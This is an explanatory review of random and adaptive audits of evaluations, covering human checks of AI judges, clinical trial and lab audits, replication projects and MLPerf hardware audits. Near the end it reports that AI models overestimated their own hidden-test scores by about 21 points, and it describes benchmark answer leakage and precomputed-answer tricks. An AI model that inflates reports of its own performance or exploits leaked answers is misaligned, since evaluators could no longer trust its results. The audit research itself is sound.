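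They also measured how often an AI judge agreed with people's choices between two chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena. At a 20% audit rate, their method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. Both numbers are high for such a wide interval, since a team that fixed its sample size in advance would need only about 360 random audits and no AI judges.

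In the simulation, auditing the items on which AI judges disagreed was markedly worse than auditing at random. Auditing items on which the judges were undecided was about as good as random, while the adaptive method saved 10% of labels. A possible reason disagreement did badly is that judges can disagree in a predictable way about items whose human label is easy to guess, and can all agree on items whose label is hard to guess.

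### Comparisons and individual scores

A correction that gives the right average can still put two models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge passes 80% of model A's answers and 78% of model B's, but the true rates are 70% and 74%. A team that pools its audits of both models will find that the judge's pass rates are 7 points too high on average. Subtracting 7 points from each gives 73% and 71%, so A still appears to be ahead.

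Mozer shows that more audits don't reduce this kind of error. The error equals the difference between the judge's average errors for the two models, which is 6 points here. The team therefore needs a separate correction for each model, and enough audits of each to estimate it. With 200 audits per model and a standard error of about 2.6 points for each rate, the difference would have a standard error of almost 4 points, too large to tell which model was better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also finds comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for a single model.

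Individual scores are even harder to correct. In the worked example, the judge gives the wrong verdict on about 1,400 of the 10,000 answers. The 200 audits correct 28 of those verdicts, but about 1,370 remain wrong, and subtracting 10 points from the average doesn't identify them.

The audits do show how far to trust a verdict. The judge passes 80% of answers, including wrong answers that make up 12% of the total, so a passed answer has an 85% chance of being right. A failed answer has a 10% chance of being right. Unlike a simple pass or fail, these probabilities show how uncertain the verdict is, but every passed answer gets the same 85%. To distinguish between passed answers, a team needs more information about each one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) therefore estimates the reliability of a panel's decision for each item.

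Several judges can supply some of that information, and even those that are often wrong can help. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined the verdicts of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks where the better of two answers was known. Li used half of the pairs of answers to learn how to interpret the judges and the other half to test the resulting probabilities. The probabilities were better with all the judges than with only the five most accurate. On a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, the score with only those five was 19% to 31% worse on three benchmarks and more than twice as bad on the fourth.

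A judge that is right 30% of the time can be as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the method can reverse the first judge's verdicts. But the method needs labelled answers to do this, and Li had labels for half of the pairs. A venue that audits 5% of its papers would have much less information about each judge.

Adding judges also has limited value when they make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three sets of 1,000 language questions, most of which asked whether one sentence follows from another. Each question also had 100 human labels, which often disagreed. They compared the spread of the models' answers with that of the human labels, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would have matched the human spread equally closely.

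The 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people per question on the three sets. By the study's extrapolation, unlimited judges of the same kind would be equivalent to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a fourth set, of comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 was equivalent to about 1.5 people. These figures measure how well a panel reproduces the range of human opinion, not how many expert audits it could replace when a question has a right answer.

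### When the human auditors are wrong

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If auditors make mistakes, the difference estimator gives an unbiased estimate of what they would have said about every answer, which may be wrong. Choi and colleagues work out the consequences of such mistakes.

Suppose that 70% of answers are right, and that auditors pass 98% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. They would pass 74.6% of all answers. More audits would narrow the interval around 74.6% until it excluded the true rate of 70%.

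If the team knows the auditors' error rates, it can use the Rogan–Gladen correction to get back to 70%. The correction divides the standard error by the difference between the two pass rates, 0.78, making it 28% larger. The team usually has to estimate the error rates, for instance by having a panel of experts settle some cases. With 70 right and 30 wrong answers settled this way, uncertainty about the auditors would by itself contribute a standard error of about 3.2 points, and auditing more answers wouldn't reduce it.

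Auditors' mistakes do more harm when the AI judge makes the same ones, perhaps because both favor fluent writing. The audit results then match the judge's marks too closely, so the judge looks more accurate than it is, and the confidence interval is narrow but centered on the wrong value. Choi and colleagues' correction for the judge's error rates assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the auditors', both among truly right answers and among truly wrong ones. When nobody knows how reliable the auditors are, one label per answer is generally not enough to recover the true rate, so the team needs repeated labels or a way to settle disputes.

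### Why a verifier can look worse as models improve

An AI judge's record can also deteriorate when nothing is wrong with the judge. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks in which an answer must meet two requirements but the verifier checks only one. In one experiment, models had to solve school mathematics problems and give the answers in a required format, and the verifier checked only the format. The researchers audited the verifier by using AUC to measure how well its scores separated successful answers from unsuccessful ones.

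After further training, the share of the model's answers in the right format rose from 42% to 98% and the overall success rate rose from 30% to 65%, but the verifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, barely better than guessing. The verifier could still identify badly formatted answers almost perfectly, but most of the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format, which a format check can't detect. In another experiment, on engine design, the success rate rose 3.6-fold while the AUC of a feasibility check fell from 0.80 to 0.51.

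If q is the share of failures that already meet the verifier's requirement, then:

AUC = (1 − q) × (AUC against failures of its own requirement) + q × (AUC against the other failures)

A perfect verifier has an AUC of 1 on its own failures and 0.5 on the others. If the others make up a share q of all failures, its overall AUC is 1 − q/2, which is 0.515 when q is 0.97. In one engine test with this value of q, a learned verifier scored 0.532, so it ranked above a perfect verifier in the audit.

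A low AUC shows that the verifier has become little help in estimating overall success. But a team may wrongly conclude that the verifier is failing at its own task and retrain it. Cieślak and Łubiński took a verifier that checked whether heart-signal software met its speed and memory limits, and retrained it to predict overall success on the improved models' outputs. Its AUC for detecting breaches of those limits fell from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91, depending on the model and type of verifier.

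The damage disappeared when they used labels for the verifier's own requirement and mixed in earlier models' outputs, which still contained many failures. A venue with a tool for matching reported numbers to logs should likewise test it on papers with mismatched numbers, and keep old examples for when new ones become rare. If the venue judged the tool by all wrong claims, the tool would seem to get worse as authors became more careful with their numbers.

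### Validation samples of medical records

Audits can also correct the data behind a study. Medical researchers often use hospital records, which cover many patients but contain errors and omissions. Reading a patient's full notes is more reliable but takes much longer, so researchers may do it only for a validation sample. Survey statisticians call this a two-phase design.

For a simple average, such as the share of patients with diabetes, researchers can use the difference estimator with the database entry in place of the judge's mark. But many medical studies look for associations, and errors can distort those even when they don't change the averages.

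Suppose heart attacks affect 12% of smokers and 6% of non-smokers, a difference of 6 points. In the database, 20% of the patients recorded as smokers don't smoke, and 10% of those recorded as non-smokers do smoke. The heart attack rate is therefore 10.8% among recorded smokers and 6.6% among recorded non-smokers, a difference of only 4.2 points. Adding patients with the same error rates won't correct this. A validation sample can provide estimates of the two error rates. If the errors are unrelated to heart attacks, researchers can then divide the 4.2 points by 0.7, the difference between the shares of real smokers in the two groups (80% and 10%), to recover the true difference of 6 points.

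This correction fails if staff record smoking more carefully after a heart attack. Researchers must then estimate recording errors separately for patients with and without heart attacks, just as a team comparing two models needs a separate correction for each.

*Multiwave validation sampling for error-prone electronic health records* (Shepherd, Han and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a mother's weight gain in pregnancy is associated with obesity or asthma in her child. The researchers checked a validation sample of 996 of the 10,335 mother-child pairs, just under 10%. They worked in six waves, using the results so far to decide which records would be most informative to check next. Some associations estimated with the checked records differed markedly from those in the unchecked data.

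## Random audits in science: a simulation and the schemes in use

Barnett and colleagues supported their proposal for random audits of laboratories mainly with a simulation in which laboratories compete to publish. The results are encouraging, but they depend heavily on how laboratories react to an audit, which the researchers had to assume. Several organisations already audit research in some form, and their schemes are a better guide to what auditors find and what happens afterwards.

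### How careless laboratories take over

The simulation adapts a model from *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, a 2016 paper by Smaldino and McElreath. It follows 100 laboratories, each with an effort level, e, between 1 and 100. In each research cycle, a laboratory takes on a new hypothesis with probability:

1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

Careful laboratories therefore test fewer hypotheses. Only 10% of the hypotheses are true. Every laboratory recognises a true one 80% of the time, but the chance that it mistakes a false one for true depends on its effort:

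false positive probability = 0.8 / (1 + 0.2e)

All the laboratories start with an effort of 75, which gives the conventional false positive probability of 5%. At the minimum effort of 1, the probability is 67%.

In the simulation, a laboratory earns a reward for every positive result it publishes, right or wrong. Its chance of a positive result in each cycle is about 8% with an effort of 75 and 68% with an effort of 1, the minimum. A laboratory making the minimum effort therefore earns almost nine times as much reward, although 88% of its positive results are false, compared with 36% at an effort of 75.

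At the end of each cycle, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. The most rewarded of another random ten then founds a new laboratory with the same effort level, or occasionally a slightly different one. Careless laboratories collect more rewards and have more successors, until almost every laboratory makes the minimum effort, even though none of them chooses to lower its effort. Barnett and colleagues ran the simulation 500 times without audits, and only one run (0.2%) avoided this decline.

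### Adding the audits

Barnett and colleagues then added auditors, who at regular intervals examine one randomly chosen laboratory that has at least 50 papers and has not been audited before. The auditors learn the laboratory's exact false positive probability, and the laboratory closes if that probability is among the worst third and above 5%.

In the simulation, an audit also raises effort by 5 points at the audited laboratory, the laboratory that founded it and any laboratories it has founded. Barnett and colleagues reasoned that laboratories linked in this way stay in touch and would worry about being audited next.

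| Time between audits | Share of papers audited | Runs that avoided the decline | Cost per published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 0.2% | None |
| 150 cycles | 0.59% | 18% | $52 |
| 75 cycles | 1.35% | 71% | $118 |
| 50 cycles | 1.94% | 95% | $169 |

The last column gives the total cost of the audits divided by the number of all papers, audited or not. It seems to be ten times too high for the method that Barnett and colleagues describe, in which one auditor checks ten papers a month. At their assumed salary of $105,000 a year, a month costs $8,750, or $875 per audited paper. Auditing 1.94% of papers would then add about $17 to the cost of each published paper. The reported $169 corresponds to a month's work on every audited paper. Their estimate of $15.9 million a year for auditing 1,824 of the 94,000 papers that the US National Institutes of Health funds annually seems too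 high for the same reason.

In each cycle of this simulation, one laboratory closes and another replaces it, so with an audit every 50 cycles, only about one laboratory in 50 is ever audited. The others, apart from the audited laboratory's relatives, carry on as before. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether the risk of an audit deters laboratories, as the deterrence condition describes. The audits work through the assumed reactions of the few laboratories they affect, and through the successors that inherit those laboratories' changed habits.

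A single venue would also struggle to copy the design. At the venue with 1,000 papers, 1.94% is 19 papers, while one audit in the simulation covers a laboratory's entire output of 50 or more. A national funder is better placed to examine a whole laboratory.

### What the result depends on

Barnett and colleagues changed one assumption at a time, starting from the version with an audit every 75 cycles.

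| Change to the simulation | Runs that avoided the decline |
|---|---|
| None | 71.4% |
| No laboratory raises its effort after an audit | 0.4% |
| Only the audited laboratory raises its effort | 5.3% |
| Only its relatives raise their effort | 42.6% |
| All of them raise it by 1 point instead of 5 | 100% |
| All of them raise it by 10 points | 9.3% |
| Only the worst 5% close after an audit | 89.6% |
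| No laboratory closes | 90.0% |
| Auditors also examine laboratories with 25 to 49 papers | 39.5% |
| Auditors miscount false positives by up to about 20% | 76.4% |
| All laboratories start with an effort of 50 | 0% |
| All laboratories start with an effort of 10 | 0% |

The audits are almost useless unless laboratories respond by trying harder. In these figures, at least, the response of related laboratories matters more than the response of the audited one, although Barnett and colleagues conclude the opposite in their text. A large response can also backfire, because laboratories that raise their effort by 10 points publish less and so found fewer successors, and their good habits die out.

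Closing bad laboratories made the results worse. But when no laboratory closes, the auditors' findings have no effect in the model, because laboratories raise their effort whatever the auditors find. The success rate would have been the same 90% if the auditors had visited and read nothing. The result for miscounting is also weak evidence that audits can tolerate mistakes, since a mistake could only affect which laboratories closed. Barnett and colleagues recognise that real laboratories might not try harder after an audit with no consequences.

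Including laboratories with fewer papers gave worse results, partly because small samples are unreliable. Suppose a laboratory's true error rate is 5%. If it has 25 papers, there is about a one in eight chance that at least 12% of them are wrong through bad luck alone. With 50 papers, the chance is about one in 26.

The most worrying failures are those at low starting effort. An effort of 50 gives a false positive probability of 7.3%, not much higher than the usual 5%, but none of the 500 runs starting at that level avoided the decline. Barnett and colleagues concede that effort may already be low in real laboratories, in which case science would need far more audits than they estimated. The simulation suggests that audits might preserve good habits but gives little reason to expect an audit rate of 2% to restore them.

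### Looking for mistakes

Auditors can't usually tell which of a laboratory's findings are false, because the study that would overturn a finding may never be published, or there may not have been time to do one. Barnett and colleagues therefore ran a separate simulation in which auditors looked for visible mistakes, such as outcome switching, where a trial reports different outcomes from the ones its researchers planned to measure. They cite a project that found outcome switching in 58 of 67 recent trials in leading medical journals.

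In this simulation, each paper with a false positive had a 25% chance of containing a mistake, and other papers never contained one. Auditors visited one laboratory every 200 cycles. Audited laboratories raised their effort by 1 point, and related laboratories raised theirs by half a point.

The audits reduced false positives from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers, and mistakes from 8.1 to 3.8. Results varied widely between runs, with 95% of runs having between 12.3 and 41.5 false positives per 100 papers without audits and between 4.2 and 34.9 with audits. About 53% of runs avoided the decline. The paper's abstract reports the drop in false positives alongside the audit rate of 1.94%, but the two figures come from different simulations.

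Real auditors would have a harder job, because correct papers contain mistakes too. Barnett and colleagues suggest allowing for this in future versions.

### Why replicating single papers didn't work

Smaldino and McElreath had tried another remedy in the original model. Other laboratories replicated some papers at random, and a laboratory was severely penalized if its positive finding failed to replicate. This did not stop the decline. According to Barnett and colleagues, removing individual poor performers had little effect because so many others were still collecting rewards.

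Barnett and colleagues believe that their audits did better because they covered a laboratory's whole output and extended to related laboratories. Judging 50 papers is certainly fairer than judging one, but when the researchers turned off the increase in effort and kept the closures, whole-laboratory audits failed almost as often as no audits. The larger difference between the two models is probably the assumption that an audit makes several laboratories more careful. In both models, punishing a few offenders leaves the rewards for everyone else unchanged.

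Changing the rewards may therefore be more effective. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) added research funding to the model, so that a laboratory has to win grants to keep running studies. False discoveries became less common when funders held a lottery among laboratories whose false positive rates were below a threshold, especially when journals also published more negative results and reviewers caught more errors. However, to run such a lottery, the funder needs to know something about every applicant's rigour, which is difficult to judge. An audit of a few laboratories would not provide that information, though it could show whether the funder's usual way of judging rigour was accurate.

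### Cancer trials and drug inspections

Clinical trials have had routine audits for decades. SWOG, a US cancer trial network supported by the National Cancer Institute, audits every institution but only some of the patients. Auditors visit each institution at least once every three years, and new members within 18 months of registering their first patient (Gonzales, 2026, *Quality Assurance Program*). They check whether staff followed the trial's protocol and submitted accurate data, especially data that could affect the main result.

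At each audit visit, SWOG randomly selects 10% of the patients who have joined its trials since the last audit, with a minimum of three. Earlier patients can also be selected. If an institution has enrolled 100 patients and falsified the records of 10, a random sample of 10 patients has about a two-thirds chance of including at least one whose records were falsified.

Institutions receive the list of selected patients four to six weeks before the visit. This gives staff time to find the records, but also to tidy them up. SWOG's auditors therefore review at least one extra patient without warning. A single surprise case is a weak check. If a fifth of the untidied records had a serious problem, one case would have only a one in five chance of revealing it.

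Auditors use a National Cancer Institute form to count major deficiencies in areas such as informed consent, eligibility, treatment and the reporting of side effects. If they suspect that someone has deliberately misrepresented data, they must telephone the institute immediately. Risk-based selection also supplements random selection. When certain institutions withdraw from a network, its organisers decide whether to do a final audit based on factors such as the number of recent patients, the importance of the trials and the institution's performance, according to the institute's *Summary of Changes to the CTMB Audit Guidelines* (2025).

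SWOG's *Internal Quality Assurance Program* (2023) recommends that institutions run their own audits because outside audits happen only every three years.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also inspects trial sites and the companies that sponsor or manage trials. *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings* compares FDA inspections with those of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Both agencies inspected 23 of the sponsors and contract research companies, so the comparison can show how far the two sets of inspectors agree.

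| Area | Organisations with a finding from either agency | Findings from both | Findings from only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 23 | 16 | 7 |
| Trial management | 19 | 17 | 2 |
| Protocol compliance | 17 | 11 | 6 |

Of the 15 findings that only one agency made, 14 came from the EMA. Some of the differences arose because the EMA has additional requirements, for example on how promptly companies maintain essential documents, so they don't show that the FDA missed 14 problems. But an organisation's record clearly depends on who inspects it. Inspectors found some fault with the documentation of all 23, so readers need to know how serious the findings were to tell a good organisation from a bad one.

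### Checking databases against patient charts

Another kind of audit, source data verification, compares the values in a research database with the original patient charts. Checking every value takes a lot of work, so auditors often check a sample. Networks of HIV clinics in Latin America and East Africa have done this for more than a decade.

*The impact of data quality and source data verification on epidemiologic inference* describes an audit in Latin America. The organisers drew 316 patient records at random from nine sites, sampling each site separately. The auditors reviewed 250 of them. They ran out of time for some of the others, and some charts were lost, destroyed or in use for patient care. They checked 14,489 values in the records they reviewed and found discrepancies in 2,480, or 17.1%.

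This rate combines values that were wrong in the database (843, or 5.8% of those checked), values that were missing from it (1,066, or 7.4%) and values the auditors couldn't verify (571, or 3.9%). Some variables were much less reliable than others. The patient's sex was wrong or missing in 1% of cases, but about a quarter of the dates of death had a discrepancy. For a study of survival, the second figure matters far more than the overall rate.

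*Lessons learned from over a decade of data audits* reports that in the networks' first round of audits, 82% of values in the Latin American database matched the charts, compared with 95% in the East African one. East African clinics used more structured records, with less free text to interpret, and the auditors there checked a different mix of variables. Individual sites ranged from 61% to 96% in Latin America and from 75% to 98% in East Africa, so a single average would have misrepresented many of them.

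The Latin American network audited four of its more error-prone sites again, and their agreement with the charts improved by 8 or 9 percentage points. This is some evidence that audits help, but sites with unusually bad results tend to look better the next time by chance, and there were no similar unaudited sites to compare them with.

Visiting clinics in several countries is expensive, so the Latin American network also tried self-audits. In the experiment reported in *Self-audits as alternatives to travel-audits for improving data quality*, the coordinating centre at Vanderbilt University chose the records at random and staff at each site checked them. Two investigators from Vanderbilt then visited three of the eight sites and checked the same records. The investigators and the site staff agreed on 94% of 8,919 entries.

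The high agreement is weak evidence that self-audits can replace visits, because most entries were correct and therefore easy to agree on. The visitors marked about 8% of entries as incorrect, or roughly 710. Both groups marked 421 as incorrect, so the self-audits caught only about 60% of the errors that the visitors saw. Some of the other differences may have been the visitors' mistakes. Self-audits could still be useful for correcting a database, with occasional visits to measure how much they miss, but they would be a poor way to deter staff from hiding something.

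### Ireland's laboratory audits

Science Foundation Ireland, then the country's main funder of competitive research, announced a more ambitious plan in 2014. Pesquisa FAPESP's *External audits to control misconduct* reports that the agency hired consulting firms to check how universities handled allegations of misconduct. The firms would also examine some randomly selected projects in detail, including how researchers had recorded and analysed their data and whether the data supported their papers. The agency's director, Mark Ferguson, wanted the audits to be constructive and educational and did not want to play "Big Brother".

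Some Irish scientists doubted consultants would understand the research well enough to check more than the formalities. John Ioannidis, a Stanford University researcher known for work on unreliable findings, thought the checks might be superficial and doubted the sample would be large enough to make a difference.

The scheme developed into two kinds of review. Science Foundation Ireland's *Research Integrity* describes a data provenance review, which is part of the progress review halfway through a grant. Outside experts look at how a research team produced one dataset and discuss the team's training, supervision and data management. In the other kind, independent evaluators assess a university's policies and how well they reach individual researchers.

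University College Cork's *Data Provenance (SFI)* tells research leaders how to prepare for the first kind. They should be able to trace all their data to its origin, and show that they see the original data themselves and help decide what to leave out. They should also explain how the team stores its data and trains its members. The leaders can cover all this in their presentation slides.

Using experts in the subject answers one of the original criticisms. But the review is now a scheduled discussion that the team can prepare for, instead of an examination of projects drawn by lottery. It may well improve data management, which is the benefit Science Foundation Ireland describes. It is less suited to estimating how many papers are wrong or catching a team that is hiding something. Even when someone alleges misconduct, the agency leaves the investigation to the university and audits only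 how the university handled it. In August 2024 the agency became part of a new funder, Research Ireland.

### Replicating a sample of the literature

Large replication projects use random samples to find out how reliable a field's results are. One of the most recent is SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that covers the social and behavioural sciences. It involved 865 researchers, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers.

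Researchers started with a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. They began replicating 198 and finished 164. The first steps used random draws, but whether a replication went ahead depended on how practical it was and whether somebody with the right skills and equipment was interested. As a result, psychology's share rose from 24% of the original sample to 35% of the completed replications, while political science's fell from 14% to 9%. The weighting method for stratified audits can't fully correct the result, because psychology experiments that are easy to repeat may differ from those that aren't, and nobody knows each paper's chance of ending up among the 164.

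By the main definition, a replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. This happened for 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%). When each paper counted equally, the success rate was 49.3%. Tyner and colleagues give a 95% interval of 43.8% to 54.7% for that rate, though the textbook formula for 164 independent papers would give a margin of almost 8 points either way. The definition of success made a larger difference than either margin of error, with rates ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions.

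Most of the replications were large enough to detect an effect as big as the original one, with a median chance of 99.6%. But the median effect fell from 0.25 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of this drop is to be expected from replicating only positive results, which are more likely to have benefited from luck. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original result was wrong.

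SCORE can measure a literature, but it was not designed to deter anybody, because the papers were already years old and their authors could not have known that somebody might replicate them. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) notes that the programme also examined how well people and machines can predict which findings will replicate. Good predictions could give evaluators a proxy score for papers that nobody has time to replicate, and the completed replications provide the audited sample needed to test that score.

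### Audits after acceptance

In 2013, Michael Farthing, then vice-chancellor of the University of Sussex, proposed that the university audit a small, random percentage of its research, before or after publication. It would check whether the raw data supported the conclusions and look for plagiarism and manipulated images. *Fear of getting caught could reduce scientific misconduct* (Gibney, 2013) reports that Farthing compared audits to speed cameras. The idea was at an early stage, and Farthing had not worked out the cost.

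You and colleagues now recommend random audits of accepted papers as part of a staged review. In the first stage, reviewers and automated tools check that a paper's main claims point to something that can settle them, such as code, data or a proof. Only papers that pass go on to a thorough review. After acceptance, the venue audits a few papers at random, for example by rerunning the code or checking a theorem. The venue could also require authors to name one primary claim and explain how to verify it.

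The first stage should reduce the number of audits that end without a verdict because files are missing. Authors may learn to supply files that look complete, but the later audits would give them a reason to supply files that work.

You and colleagues do not recommend a particular audit rate, but they argue that even a low one can make it unprofitable to submit a fragile or fabricated result. They also suggest publishing the findings as additions to the paper, to keep the process corrective rather than punitive. These two aims conflict. At an audit rate of 5%, deterrence requires a loss at least 19 times the gain, and an author who keeps the publication with an embarrassing note attached may lose far less. Under a corrective scheme, readers could still learn which results failed, and the venue could still get an error rate.

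A group called Audit Clinical Evidence already publishes audits of medical trials. Its founders, Jané and Mvududu, explain in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (2026) that it checks whether the reported numbers could be real. One of its tests, GRIM, checks averages of whole numbers. If 15 people each give a whole-number answer, the average must be a whole number divided by 15, so rounded to two decimals it can be 3.40 or 3.47 but not 3.45.

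The first audit examined three papers on exercise as a treatment for depression in heart patients. They appeared to describe overlapping parts of the same trial, but listed three different ethics approvals. For the main outcome, seven of the nine pairs of averages and standard deviations failed GRIM or a related test. The second audit examined a small trial that mislabelled standard errors as standard deviations. With about 16 people in each group, the error made the treatment look about four times as effective as it was. Of 24 meta-analyses that reported an effect for the trial, 19 inflated it.

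These two audits found 139 violations of research integrity, by the group's own classification, which includes minor issues. The number doesn't show how common violations are, because the trials were not a random sample. The group invites people to report trials that worry them and gives priority to concerns that are specific, reproducible and relevant to clinical research. This is a sensible way to find important errors, especially when one mistake can spread to 19 other papers. But a researcher whose fabricated data looks plausible has little reason to fear an audit, because nobody is likely to report the trial.

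The group sends its reports to the journals, publishes them, and keeps a public log of the correspondence until each journal decides what to do. It cannot correct a paper itself.

### Cost, burden and fairness

Some researchers would see audits as taking money away from research, but Barnett and colleagues reply that poor research already wastes far more. They cite an estimate that 85% of health and medical research gives no return, which would be $228 billion of the $268 billion spent worldwide in 2012. Even the higher of the two cost estimates for their audits is a tiny fraction of that. But the comparison is only useful if audits would recover some of the waste, and the evidence for this comes from the simulation. Their estimate covers the auditors' salaries but not the cost of setting up and governing the system. They suggest using software to flag laboratories for human auditors, which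 would be cheaper but would make the audits risk-based rather than random.

A separate objection is that audits also take up the time of the people being audited. At an Irish seminar described in the National Research Integrity Forum's *Responsible Research and Innovation* (2017), an audience member asked whether universities could adopt the compliance system used in the life sciences. Nicholas Steneck, a historian who studies research integrity, thought it worth trying in principle but expected researchers to resist. James Parry, head of the UK Research Integrity Office, pointed out that research integrity teams had fewer resources than financial auditors. Some universities had only one or two people responsible for the whole institution.

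Sampling limits this burden because most laboratories will never be audited. But it concentrates the burden on a few laboratories, whose staff may find an audit stressful even if they have done nothing wrong. Paying audited laboratories for the time they lose would help.

Parry also warned against judging a whole institution by a bad result in one team. A university with 100 laboratories might have one that is careless, and a random audit would occasionally select it. One audit per university can contribute to a national estimate, but it is not enough to rank universities. Farthing responded to the worry about reputation by saying that volunteering for audits makes a university look strong.

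Individual laboratories can suffer unfairly too. Barnett and colleagues worry that an average report could damage a laboratory in a culture that expects everyone to be excellent. Publishing only failed audits would avoid this but make the system less transparent and probably less trusted. They also assumed that no laboratory would be audited twice, because two audits in a few years would seem unfair, but a laboratory that had passed would then have no further reason to worry. They suggest a grace period after each audit as a compromise.

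Closing laboratories would cause the most bitter disputes. Powerful professors could challenge the verdict in public, and staff from a closed laboratory could take their bad habits elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues' results suggest starting without closures. They propose a pilot audit of five to ten randomly chosen laboratories that have recently won funding, possibly without releasing the results. The pilot would show how much time audits take, how researchers react, and whether experienced auditors can reach a verdict, but it would be too small to show whether audits improve research.

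## Audit schemes in AI evaluation

AI evaluators already audit hardware speeds, benchmark answer keys and AI-written papers. They check anywhere from one or two systems per round to every run on a leaderboard.

### MLPerf's hardware audits

The MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies test their own systems and send the scores, code and logs to MLCommons, the industry group that runs the benchmarks. The announcement of MLPerf Inference v6.0, a round for systems that run trained models, lists 24 participating organisations.

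Every MLPerf submission gets some scrutiny. The submission rules require each submitter to review at least one other submission, and let all submitters inspect all the results and code. Submitters have a commercial reason to check their rivals' work closely. If one objects to a result, a committee on which every submitter has a seat decides what to do.

Recent versions of the inference rules provide for full audits of up to two systems per round. A lottery picks one by drawing a submitter and then one of that submitter's systems. The review committee can add another, for instance because the hardware is new or the score is surprising. Both must come from the Closed division, where everyone runs the same model, and from the Available category. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* defines Available systems as those whose components are all on sale or for rent in the cloud.

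If all 24 organisations had an eligible system, the lottery would give each a 4.2% chance of an audit, close to the 5% at the venue with 1,000 papers. A company with ten eligible systems would have the same 4.2% chance as a company with one, so each of its systems would have a 0.4% chance. To deter cheating, the loss from a failed audit would have to be 23 times the gain if the failure discredited everything the company submitted, and 239 times the gain if it discredited only the audited result.

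One random audit per round also gives little information about how many submissions are wrong. MLPerf aims for two inference rounds a year, so ten random audits would take five years. Even if all ten passed, as many as a quarter of submissions could be wrong.

Under the *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022), the auditor connects to the submitter's machine remotely, or directs the submitter's staff over a shared screen, for between four hours and several days. The auditor first checks that the processors, memory, network cards and software match the submission, then reruns any or all of the benchmarks, choosing them freely or at random. By convention, a rerun speed that differs from the submitted speed by more than 2% is materially different. The rerun must also meet the benchmark's accuracy target.

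The auditor can look for tricks that an ordinary rerun would reproduce, such as storing answers in advance instead of computing them. To rule this out, the auditor can ask the submitter to damage the model by removing a layer. A system that computes its answers should then run about as fast as before but give bad answers, so if the answers are still good, they didn't come from the model.

When the audited system differs from the submission, the submitter must explain the difference in writing to the auditor and MLCommons. During the review period, submitters can fix problems that their rivals find. If the committee rejects a fix, it can ask the submitter to withdraw the result or move it to the Open division, which allows other models. The committee may waive problems that affect performance by less than 2% and don't change the order of competitors. After publication, the threshold is higher,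 and a fix must lower performance by more than 5% to meet it.

These consequences are mild. A company that withdraws a false result loses roughly what it stood to gain. The committee keeps its deliberations and decisions confidential, which limits the damage to the company's reputation. The rare audits are therefore probably a weaker deterrent than scrutiny from rivals, who can read every submission. Confidentiality also prevents the public from learning how many submissions needed correcting.

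MLPerf's audits leave out hardware that isn't on sale yet, which outsiders are least able to test. MLPerf partly makes up for this by requiring a company that submits a "Preview" system to resubmit it later as an "Available" one, with equal or better performance, allowing for noise. If the company doesn't, MLPerf marks the earlier result as invalid.

### Self-reported scores and reruns

Companies can also run an MLPerf benchmark without submitting the result for review, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require them to disclose that the result is unverified. Even a reviewed result may be less thoroughly checked than readers expect. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* describes the company's results from the September 2026 round as validated, but MLPerf's rules allow a result to pass review without anyone but the submitter running the machine.

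Other leaderboards mix checked and unchecked scores. SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, has put a check mark on entries that its own team could reproduce and has listed others based on files from the submitters. A leaderboard like this should publish the share of entries it has rerun and how it chose them. Developers who expect to pass are more likely to offer access, so the checked entries may not be representative of the rest. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, started by researchers at Princeton University, runs agents itself in a shared test system instead of relying on developers' scores.

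Self-reported scores can be too high even when nobody cheats. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The models could test their work on some cases, but the official score came from hidden ones. On the 21 tasks where a comparison was possible, the same work scored an average of 18 points higher on the visible cases. When asked to forecast their hidden scores, the models guessed 21 points too high on average.

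A leaderboard based on the visible cases would have ranked the models in mostly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which would have risen from eighth place to fifth because its visible scores were 35 points higher than its hidden ones. An auditor who reran its work on the visible cases would have confirmed the inflated score.

A rerun also can't show whether a model already knew the answers. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For each, they considered three ways answers could have reached a model: its training data, searches during the test, and the test software itself. They could not rule out any of the 27 possible leaks.

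This result partly reflects a strict rule that missing evidence never counts as proof that a leak is closed. Yang and colleagues confirmed actual leaks in four set-ups, all through the test software, one of them in an older version. Two of them independently made 117 judgements and agreed on 90 (77%) before resolving the rest.

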